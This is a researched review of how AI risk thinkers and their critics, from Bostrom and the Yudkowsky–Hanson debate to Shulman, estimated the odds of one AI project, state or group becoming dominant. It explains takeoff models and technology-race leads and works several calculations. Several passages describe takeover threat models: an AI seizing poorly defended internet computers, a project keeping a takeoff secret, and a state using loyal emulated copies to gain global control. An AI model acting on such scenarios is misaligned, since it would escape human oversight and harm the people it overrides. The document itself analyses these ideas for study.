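# Stated probabilities that one AI project, state or group ends up dominant: the estimates of AI risk thinkers and their critics, 2006 to 2026

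## What a stated probability of one dominant actor refers to

Some AI researchers expect AI systems to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. This could make AI progress much faster, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. The first company, state or AI system to go through one might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from running the world. Alternatively, many companies and states might go through one at about the same time and keep competing, much as they do now. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers, economists and forecasters have stated odds on which of these outcomes will happen.

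Whether one actor ends up dominant affects what people who worry about AI should work on. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, argues that if a single AI makes all the decisions, its values may be the only problem to solve, whereas if many agents hold power, it may matter more to set up institutions that keep them cooperating with each other and with humans. But the stated odds are hard to compare because people use the same word for several different events.

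### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist.

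To create a singleton by force, an actor needs a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project (the company, laboratory or state programme that builds an AI) would have one if it could disable every rival project and every army before any of them reacted. The level required changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism discussion site, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

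Writers disagree about how much more powerful an actor must be to count as dominant. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough. He cites the United States' failure to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age tools and have met all attempts at contact with violence. The island is weak evidence, as he concedes, because industrial countries have little to gain there. His standard is also stricter than Bostrom's, because it requires the winner to be able to impose its values at an acceptable moral cost. Anyone who includes that requirement in the definition will give lower odds of dominance.

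An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds overriding power after advanced AI arrives, and multipolar if several actors hold comparable power. If the United States and China ran equally capable AI systems and neither could overrule the other, the outcome would be multipolar. *Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as stable once it exists, while a multipolar world may persist or later turn into a singleton. A forecaster's stated probability of one dominant actor can therefore depend on the date they have in mind.

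Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In the next chapter of his book, he shifts these boundaries a little, so that a fast takeoff can last weeks and a slow one lasts at least "many years".

The lead is how far ahead of the next project the front-runner is, measured in time. With the atomic bomb, the United States had a lead of 49 months over the Soviet Union, which first built one in 1949. Bostrom found that the leads for six twentieth-century military and space technologies ranged from one month for human spaceflight to 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

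A credence is a person's own probability for a claim. Someone with a credence of 20% in a multipolar outcome thinks some other outcome is four times as likely.

### Four events under one name

Event (a), the broadest, is that one agency of any kind eventually runs Earth. Bostrom calls the claim that this will happen the singleton hypothesis, and in his note, published in a journal in 2006, he judged it more likely true than not. The claim has no deadline and does not require AI, so a world government that grew out of treaties over several centuries would make it true.

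In event (b), called a local takeoff or foom, one small AI project outgrows the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson (2017) set out the steps in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. A team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Meanwhile everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. The team and its AI become better than the whole outside world at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources, and they use that ability to grow until they are more powerful than the rest of the world economy. The whole process takes hours to months.

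Hanson thought the scenario much less likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known proponent, did. He argued that a person can believe that machines will soon become far smarter than humans, and that a world full of such machines will innovate much faster than ours, and still give event (b) a low probability. Expecting event (b) also requires believing that one team, small at the start, could get better at improving itself than everyone else put together.

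Event (c) is that one project could take over, whether or not it does. Bostrom compares this to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. It could have threatened to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and no singleton formed.

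A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, doubted the advantage itself. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, the commenter argued, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. But if Bostrom is right about the advantage, one state could have taken over during those four years and did not. He thinks that whether an actor able to take over would do so depends on what kind of actor it is. A human organisation may hold back because it has moral limits, dislikes large gambles, is unsure how a takeover would turn out or cannot coordinate its own members. An AI might have fewer of these constraints.

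In event (d), a state or a group of people dominates by means of AI. The 2005 note already said that a single state, an elite group or even one individual might obtain superintelligence first and form a singleton. For states, the question is often economic. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leading AI country likely could, though not automatically, and the route it considers ends with that country producing more than 99% of global output. It leaves aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. A probability for that claim is therefore about what a country could do economically, and the probability that it ends up ruling the others may well be lower.

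A small group that uses AI to seize control of a state has carried out an AI-enabled coup and dominates that state. It dominates the world only if the state does.

### How one person can give four numbers

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and sorts them as in the table. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of future | Futures | (a) One agency eventually | (b) Small project outgrows the world | (c) One project could take over | (d) State or group dominates through AI |
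|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small project outgrows the world and its AI takes control | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A state uses its AI programme to dominate all other states | 10 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A project could take over but holds back, and the world stays divided | 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| No project gets far ahead, and states merge over centuries | 45 | yes | no | no | no |
| No project gets far ahead, and the world stays divided | 35 | no | no | no | no |
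| **Probability** | **100** | **60%** | **5%** | **20%** | **10%** |

This forecaster could give 60%, 5%, 20% or 10% as "the probability of a singleton" without changing her mind, so two people who give 60% and 5% may hold the same view of the future.

### Speed, and what follows from speed

Other disagreements are real, and there it helps to know what they are about. Many arguments for one dominant actor run through the speed of takeoff, and a standard rule of probability separates the two parts of such an argument:

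P(one actor) = P(fast) × P(one actor | fast) + P(slow) × P(one actor | slow)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(one actor | fast) is the probability of one dominant actor if takeoff is fast. For simplicity, every takeoff here is either fast or slow.

Take three invented people, again with invented numbers. Ann thinks fast and slow takeoff equally likely. She gives one dominant actor a 90% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one:

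0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Ben agrees with Ann about what each speed would lead to, but he gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Carla agrees with Ann about speed. She doubts that one actor would come out on top at either speed, and puts the chance at 30% after a fast takeoff and 6% after a slow one:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.18

Ben and Carla both state 18%. If they and Ann learned that takeoff will be fast, Ben would go to 90% and agree with Ann, while Carla would go only to 30%. Evidence about speed can therefore settle Ben's disagreement with Ann, but Carla would still disagree with Ann about whether rivals would keep up.

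Writers have mostly given the second factor in words, not numbers. Bostrom thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. With a moderate takeoff, "it could easily go either way". Using three speeds adds a third term to the formula. These judgments can't be put straight into it, because two projects can take off together and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the front-runner has a six-month lead. The AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more to become vastly superhuman. The front-runner's AI is vastly superhuman by month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. So in a moderate takeoff, a lead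 that is ordinary by historical standards might be enough for dominance, provided that most of the acceleration comes at the end.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a guest passage for Grace's summary, tied the result closely to an abrupt jump in ability. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. So most of his probability that a small group wins comes from the fast term. Hanson's objection is closer to Carla's. He accepts that a world of smart machines may innovate very fast as a whole, but questions why one team would leave the others behind.

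### Several AIs that act as one

Actors are easy to count when each has its own aims and can act against the others, but harder to count if several AIs coordinate so closely that they never come into conflict. Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require anyone to be in command. He would count a world where all advanced individuals or cultures came to share the same basic values, or where everyone followed a self-enforcing moral code. The EA Forum's entry on the term likewise requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

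*Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to pass for a single agent. It also describes a merger between unequal AIs. A weaker AI with 30% of the pair's resources surrenders rather than fights, and in return the stronger one rewrites its goals so that it will spend up to 30% of the resources on what the weaker one wanted. The merger turns two actors into one with a mixed set of aims.

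Sharing the same software does not by itself make copies of an AI one dominant actor. Grace notes that the copies could together be far more capable than humanity and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control them. A thousand identical copies serving a thousand competing firms make a multipolar world, but most people would call them one actor if they pursued one goal together.

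Forecasters disagree about how to classify an intermediate case, in which AIs with somewhat different goals keep a durable agreement. Those who count separate sets of goals will call it multipolar, while those who ask whether serious conflict is still possible will call it unipolar, much as people speak of the United States as one actor despite its hundreds of millions of citizens. The same expectation about AI can therefore lead to a low or a high probability of one dominant actor. Cooperation against humans doesn't determine how many actors there are either. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, thinks that AIs will probably cooperate too well for humans to play them off against each other, which is a weaker claim than that one AI will be ahead of the rest.

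### What counts as a stated probability

This report uses explicit numbers first, each with the event it refers to and any condition the person attached. It treats a 30% chance of one dominant actor "if takeoff is fast" as a conditional estimate, not an overall forecast. Verbal verdicts come second, and only if the words fix a range. "More likely than not" qualifies because it means above 50%, but "a serious possibility" does not because it could mean almost anything. Estimates known only through someone else's account are labelled second-hand. The report records no figure for people who gave neither a number nor such a verdict, however strong their opinions.

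A probability of AI takeover or of human extinction does not count as a probability of one dominant actor. Many AIs could take control from humans and then share power or fight over it. Takeover by AI also differs from victory by a state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and lists loss of control over the AI as a separate danger of racing for it. Mateusz similarly notes that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation but be unable to reliably give dominance to the country that built it.

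A probability of extinction is even further from a probability of one dominant actor. The EA Forum's entry on decisive strategic advantage observes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen and then broke down for lack of maintenance would have caused extinction without becoming dominant. A hypothetical forecaster who gives AI takeover a 40% chance might give a single ruling AI 35% or 5%, and nobody can work out which from the 40%.

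## 2006 to 2013: Bostrom's first verdict and the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

Bostrom judged a singleton more likely than not, mainly because of a historical trend toward larger political units. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and states have since formed regional alliances and international bodies. He cited Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) for this pattern and argued that, if it continues, it points to a single agency for the whole planet.

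He also described what might carry the trend further. Separate states have trouble preventing arms races and solving other problems that require everyone to act together, so support for a singleton might grow as those problems get worse. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to set up, but cryptography might hinder types that need strong central control. He also listed a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, as possible routes to a singleton.

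His verdict is about event (a), which has no deadline and does not require AI, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought AI was to create a singleton. Someone who gave AI a 5% chance of creating one and treaties a 50% chance, or the reverse, could have written the same sentence.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton was about coordination from early on. In a mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. As an example of a future without a singleton, he gave Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which colonists waste resources because nobody coordinates them.

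The historical trend supports the verdict only weakly. Nation states can tax people and allocate territory, which are two of the powers in Bostrom's definition. The United Nations cannot tax a large member or allocate its territory without its consent, so the latest steps in the trend differ in kind from the earlier ones. The world has also split into more states. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. States also often grew because they had to compete with their neighbours, and a world government would have none. The trend could just as well end with three or four large blocs.

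Bostrom's verdict has no deadline, which gives states more chances to merge. But a very slow unification might have to cover more than one planet, because under his definition a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question and thought that people might prevent a singleton if its costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

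### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, about event (b), in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts along with guest posts by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist James Miller.

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described intelligence as the power to find rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Car parts put together at random, for example, would almost never form something that could travel. Evolution can find designs that work, but it needs hundreds of generations to do anything, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts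 in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky then distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it produces. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not make evolution work better. People invented writing and science, which help them think, but they still have much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, nearly all the progress was in the products, while the process that made them hardly changed. He thought the few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, were important enough to begin new epochs in the history of life.

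An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the process itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at a constant speed c, the distance x grows in a straight line:

dx/dt = c, so x = ct

If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially:

dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting distance and k is a constant. Distance stands for the AI's ability, and speed for how fast it improves.

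He expected an AI's growth to be either flat or explosive, depending on whether its ability was above some threshold. An AI too weak to understand its own design could no more improve it than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain. Above the threshold, each improvement would help the AI find the next one.

This assumes that the AI's ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each gain in intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. He also thought that human minds have obvious flaws, such as neurons that run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and scientists' habit of spending much of their effort on red herrings and silly ideas. He estimated that correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of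 science at least a thousandfold.

Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a good reply to the argument from flaws, because nobody can tell from a list of flaws how long they will take to fix. The argument from evolution is stronger, but it only covers the range up to human intelligence, and a foom requires the returns to stay high well beyond that.

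Many projects might improve themselves at the same time, so Yudkowsky also had to explain why the gains would stay inside one of them. He thought a well-designed AI would need little from outside beyond a few programmers to teach it at first and, later, a large pool of electronic data. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. He also thought projects with different values would have less reason to share their results than scientists in one field do.

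If one AI got far enough ahead, trading ideas with the others might no longer be worthwhile. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a dialogue set at the dawn of humanity, in which a sceptic predicts that early humans will go on trading with chimpanzees. The sceptic relies on comparative advantage, the theory that both sides can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The other speaker answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything the chimpanzee could give in return.

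In a list of his positions dated 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected an AI takeoff, or "foom", to be fast by human standards, but that two years would be fast enough for his argument. He measured time by the number of operations a processor can do one after another, which at 2 gigahertz is about 10¹⁵ in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He thought this a narrow range for something that runs at computer speed.

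Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is not unheard-of. If takeoff is that slow, the project needs to keep its work secret as well as improve quickly.

### How confident Yudkowsky was

Yudkowsky's list includes no probability for a foom. He called it "likely" that a foom would be fast "if it happens at all", and wrote that the default outcome of a foom was an AI with the wrong values. Both claims are conditional on a foom happening, so neither gives the chance that one AI ends up dominant.

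He sounded more confident two years later, but still gave no number or range. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a sceptical post about the Singularity Institute on the discussion site LessWrong, was online by 17 August 2010 and drew a long reply, evidently by Yudkowsky. He told the poster to compare a future in which AIs take off with one in which they don't, and ask which makes more sense. He also called foom the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough to support it. These remarks suggest that he gave foom a high probability.

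### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

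Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought comparing a mouse with a self-improving AI missed the point. Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when the thing doing the thinking improves. Engelbart's case still shows that a team can have a real loop of self-improvement without getting far ahead.

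Hanson based his forecast on the history of economic growth. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* divides the human past into periods with different economic doubling times. The table shows the paper's estimates for hunting and farming, and the fifteen years that Hanson later used for today's economy.

| Main way of living | World output doubles about every | Speed-up over the previous period |
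|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times |

If the next transition brings another speed-up of 60 to 250 times, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent version, in which Hanson says the world economy will probably enter such a transition sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continue. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause.

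Critics objected that Hanson's evidence was too limited to support his predictions. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a response to Hanson's more recent wording of his argument, argues that three past transitions are too few to predict how long a fourth will take. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions when such extrapolation is allowed, arguing that nobody would use the pace of past economic transitions to predict the effects of a huge nuclear bomb. In the comments, Hanson replied that his critic appealed to uncertainty without offering another basis for estimating the rate.

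In 2008, Yudkowsky objected that the forecast ignored what the next big invention would be. He found it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the invention was a superintelligent AI or a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Hanson replied that he was giving an unconditional estimate for whichever innovation came next, and was not claiming that all of them would have the same effect. That makes the estimate coherent, but less useful to anyone who already expects the next innovation to be an AI that can redesign itself.

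Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, he argued, growth should have sped up far more when human culture appeared than it did with farming or industry. In Hanson's data, the three jumps were of similar size. Yudkowsky denied that his theory predicted a larger jump for culture, because an improvement in products can also have a huge effect by leading to many others. He was asking what would happen if recursion were added to a process that was already accelerating without it. If he is right, the record of growth neither refutes his theory nor does much to support it.

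### Why fast growth need not produce one winner

If everyone's output doubles every month, a team with 1% of the world economy still has 1% a year later. The team can become dominant only if its output grows much faster than everyone else's. So Hanson treated the gap between the winner and the others as a separate question from the speed of growth.

He listed factors that would widen or narrow the gap. A winner gets further ahead if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if one victory makes the next easier. The gap narrows if rivals can copy each other, or if they buy supplies from each other, because the suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, such as how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvement. The two mainly disagreed about which factors would matter most.

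Hanson thought the size of a lead depended mostly on how easily others could copy innovations. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans got far ahead of other animals. He attributed these huge leads mainly to the difficulty of passing innovations between forms of life or between species. Farmers and industrialists could learn from each other much more easily, and their leads were far smaller. He expected rival AI projects to be more like industrialists, and repeated this view in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to be roughly as far ahead of its rivals as humans are of chimpanzees.

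Hanson said the AI scenario he understood best was whole brain emulation, in which a computer copy of a particular human brain thinks as the original does. In "Emulations Go Foom", he predicted that dozens of groups would try to build an emulation as soon as a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. Once one succeeded, others would invest heavily in the race. He thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways of making an emulation.

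The first group with a working emulation would then have to make it cheap. Hanson thought this would take many small improvements, so a different group might be the first to sell emulations, and another might be the first to make them very cheaply. He thought the leader might earn trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he found it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over.

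A one-year lead would still be enormous if the leader kept its growth to itself. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, and one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold. So Hanson's conclusion depends less on the lead being short than on rivals sharing in the leader's growth by copying it or trading with it. His decade-long transition supports his conclusion, because rivals would have several years to catch up before growth reached full speed.

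### Hanson's 1% at second hand

The figure of about 1% that people attribute to Hanson is second-hand. It comes from a commenter on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, who wrote that this was Hanson's probability of an AI being able to foom and destroy the world. Hanson reportedly thought this was high enough to justify precautions.

Another commenter described the event more narrowly. In that version, the 1% is the chance that a very small group builds an AI that takes over the world, growing very quickly from a millionth or less of the size of the rest of the world economy to much larger than it. The commenter also reported that Hanson put the wider existential risk from AI at between 1% and 50%, including risks from AI built by large companies or governments, wars that start from an AI arms race, and evolution among AIs that destroys everything people value. Emulations reportedly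 made up 80% of what he meant by AI. Both commenters paraphrased Hanson.

The starting size matters a lot. World output in 2010 was tens of trillions of dollars, so a project with a millionth of it would have had tens of millions of dollars a year. That project would have to double about twenty times to match the rest of the world, even if nobody else grew. A state programme that began with a thousandth of world output would not count, even if it became completely dominant. The 1% is therefore an estimate for event (b), and Hanson's probability of one dominant actor of any kind could be much higher. The range of 1% to 50% doesn't give that probability, because it includes many disasters in which no actor becomes dominant.

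In his own words, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson later put a similar scenario at much less than 1% because it "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". Here he and Yudkowsky do the arithmetic differently. Suppose that a foom requires three independent things to be true, and that each has a 30% chance. The probability is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

Now suppose instead that there are three independent routes to a foom, each with a 30% chance, and that any one of them is enough:

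1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.66

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who find each step about equally plausible can end up at 3% and 66%. Hanson thinks a small project needs an unusually large advance, which must improve abilities broadly and stay secret for a long time. Yudkowsky thinks several different arguments each lead to a foom.

### Shulman's emulations with shared aims

Shulman accepted Hanson's premise that people would build brain emulations, but argued that one project could still take over. His first essay, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", begins when a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wages. From then on, the project can add experts by copying the ones it has, and only the supply of computers limits how many it can run.

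Shulman put this into a simple equation. Let s be the number of researcher-years that the project has spent on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware it has, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as s rises, because research makes emulations more efficient. Suppose that a project has built up 1,000 researcher-years and runs 1,000 emulated researchers. It will need a year to double its stock of research. If it suddenly gets enough hardware for a million, it will need about nine hours. If efficiency doubles whenever the stock of research does, the next doubling also takes nine hours. If efficiency rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

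A government could supply the hardware by handing over a large part of the nation's server farms. Shulman expected governments to take over any private project they found out about. If they did not, the project could sell music, computer games and books made by fast emulations without revealing who had made them, or make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

Hanson thought this was bad economics. The cost of using an emulated engineer is what the project could have earned by renting it out, so the project's own research is not as cheap as it looks. Miller added that a rival that could expect to profit in the long run could raise as much money as it needed on the capital markets.

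Shulman replied that the project couldn't sell its technology without losing control of it, since rivals would copy the design. By waiting, it would keep a monopoly and make the technology more valuable. His argument holds if selling emulations gives away the design. But he had also argued that the project could safely sell the emulations' work over the internet, and in that case Hanson is right that using them for research means giving up income. The project might still choose research if it brought much higher returns than anything the project could sell.

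Hanson argued that a takeover would require a cartel or a world government. Ordinary cartels tend to fall apart because their members want different things. In comments under Hanson's post, Shulman suggested that the first project could avoid this problem by scanning a few able people with a common ideology and copying them until it had millions of workers who all started with exactly the same aims. These workers could buy up hardware in many countries, lobby governments and make deals together.

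He also described how a state could do this. A country with a large share of the world's computers would run a secret programme and scan only people who were both loyal and able. Its officials could test the copies' loyalty exhaustively, even by destroying some of them. To keep the copies' values from changing, the officials could regularly return to saved versions and have earlier copies check later ones. Some copies would control military robots and watch the population, while others did research at a thousand or a million times human speed. Eventually, they would extend the state's control to the rest of the planet, creating what Shulman called a "global singleton" with the values of the national project.

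Shulman was describing event (d), in which a state dominates by means of AI, in 2008. So people who discussed AI takeover were already considering states and small groups long before 2020. In his own guest post, Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars on emulation projects, and he feared that the United States and China would each take huge risks with safety to win.

Hanson doubted that copies would stay united. He noted that twins fight and that people with a common ideology split into factions. He also thought that a project seeking profit would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, who were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman's methods for keeping values fixed are a partial answer, but they work only if the people in charge want a united faction and have time to test for it. A state might meet both conditions, but a company racing to sell its first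 emulations probably would not.

Shulman gave no probability for any of this in the essay, writing only that a project "could plausibly" obtain the hardware for an intelligence explosion. His second essay, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", discusses Hanson's picture of a competitive market in which emulations rent their hardware and lose it if they can't pay.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about how likely states were to fight over emulations. Hanson compared Shulman's comments to paranoid rants. He argued that firms and nations would adopt emulations to make money, as they do with most technologies that lower costs, and that war had become rare. Shulman answered that he did not think peace was impossible, but he expected a state that could safely disarm all the others to do so, unless there were treaties backed by inspections or the leading developer had good motives.

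## 2014 to 2017: Bostrom's Superintelligence and Hanson's objection

Shulman had described how a state could take over the world with emulations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked more generally whether any AI project could get far enough ahead to do so. His answer depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts. In a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, governments would have time to negotiate treaties and try different policies. A moderate takeoff, over months or years, would leave some time to react but not to build new institutions, and a small group might keep it secret. A fast takeoff could be over within minutes or days, before anyone noticed anything unusual.

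### Why Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff

History offers no example of such a rapid change, as Bostrom acknowledged. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff improbable, and he explained why with a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

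Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once an AI reached human level. Its owners could run it on more computers, and if it had first run on a single PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. The AI might also have a lot left to read, and a program that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read far faster could master the Library of Congress within weeks.

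Not every AI could make these gains. Bostrom noted that a project that already needs expensive supercomputers can't cheaply get a thousand times more of them. The gain from reading also depends on the AI not having already absorbed the material. His argument fits today's large language models poorly on both counts, because companies train them on much of the public internet with very expensive computers.

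He also expected optimization power to grow. People would put more effort into a promising AI, and past the crossover the AI itself would do most of the work. He illustrated this with a model in which I is the AI's ability, c is the constant effort from outside, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Before the AI contributes anything, its ability grows as

dI/dt = c × I

and doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI begins to contribute as much as the outsiders do, and the equation becomes

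dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold just before month 18. The equation gives infinite ability at month 18, which physical limits would prevent. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, and its result depends on the assumption that improving the AI keeps getting easier.

Bostrom concluded that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely", though he did not rule out a slow one. This puts the combined probability of a fast or medium takeoff above 50%, but he did not say how to divide it between the two. The division matters a lot because he expected a fast takeoff to produce one leader almost automatically and thought a medium one might or might not produce one.

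Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He thought Bostrom had shown that the risks deserved serious research but had "hardly" settled whether one project could get far ahead. He cited two doubts about the equation. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which suggests that extra optimization power may achieve less than Bostrom expected. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought AI might run into problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, so that recalcitrance would rise. He suggested that human intelligence may face the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses.

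### How long leads have lasted

To find out whether a second project would still be close behind, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the leads in six twentieth-century technology races.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
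| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The date for the Soviet fusion bomb refers to the first test in which most of the power came from fusion. In 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that got some of its power from fusion, and counting that test would make the gap much shorter.

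All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But the sample is small and includes only two leading countries, both spending heavily to catch up with each other. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. So a lead in pure ideas can also last for years if the leader keeps them secret.

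### A six-month lead against three takeoffs

Suppose a takeoff makes an AI 1,000 times more capable, one project starts six months before its only rival, and neither copies the other. The table uses invented numbers to show how far ahead the leader is when it finishes its takeoff. In the "steady" column, ability grows by the same percentage every month. In the "late" column, ability only doubles in the first three-quarters of the takeoff, then grows 500-fold in the last quarter.

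| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, late growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Has not started | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Two years | 18 months into its takeoff | 5.6 times | 500 times |
| Twenty years | 19.5 years into its takeoff | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |

For steady growth, the advantage is 1,000 raised to the power of the lead divided by the length of the takeoff. With a two-year takeoff, this is

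1,000^(6/24) ≈ 5.6

and with a twenty-year takeoff, it is

1,000^(6/240) ≈ 1.2

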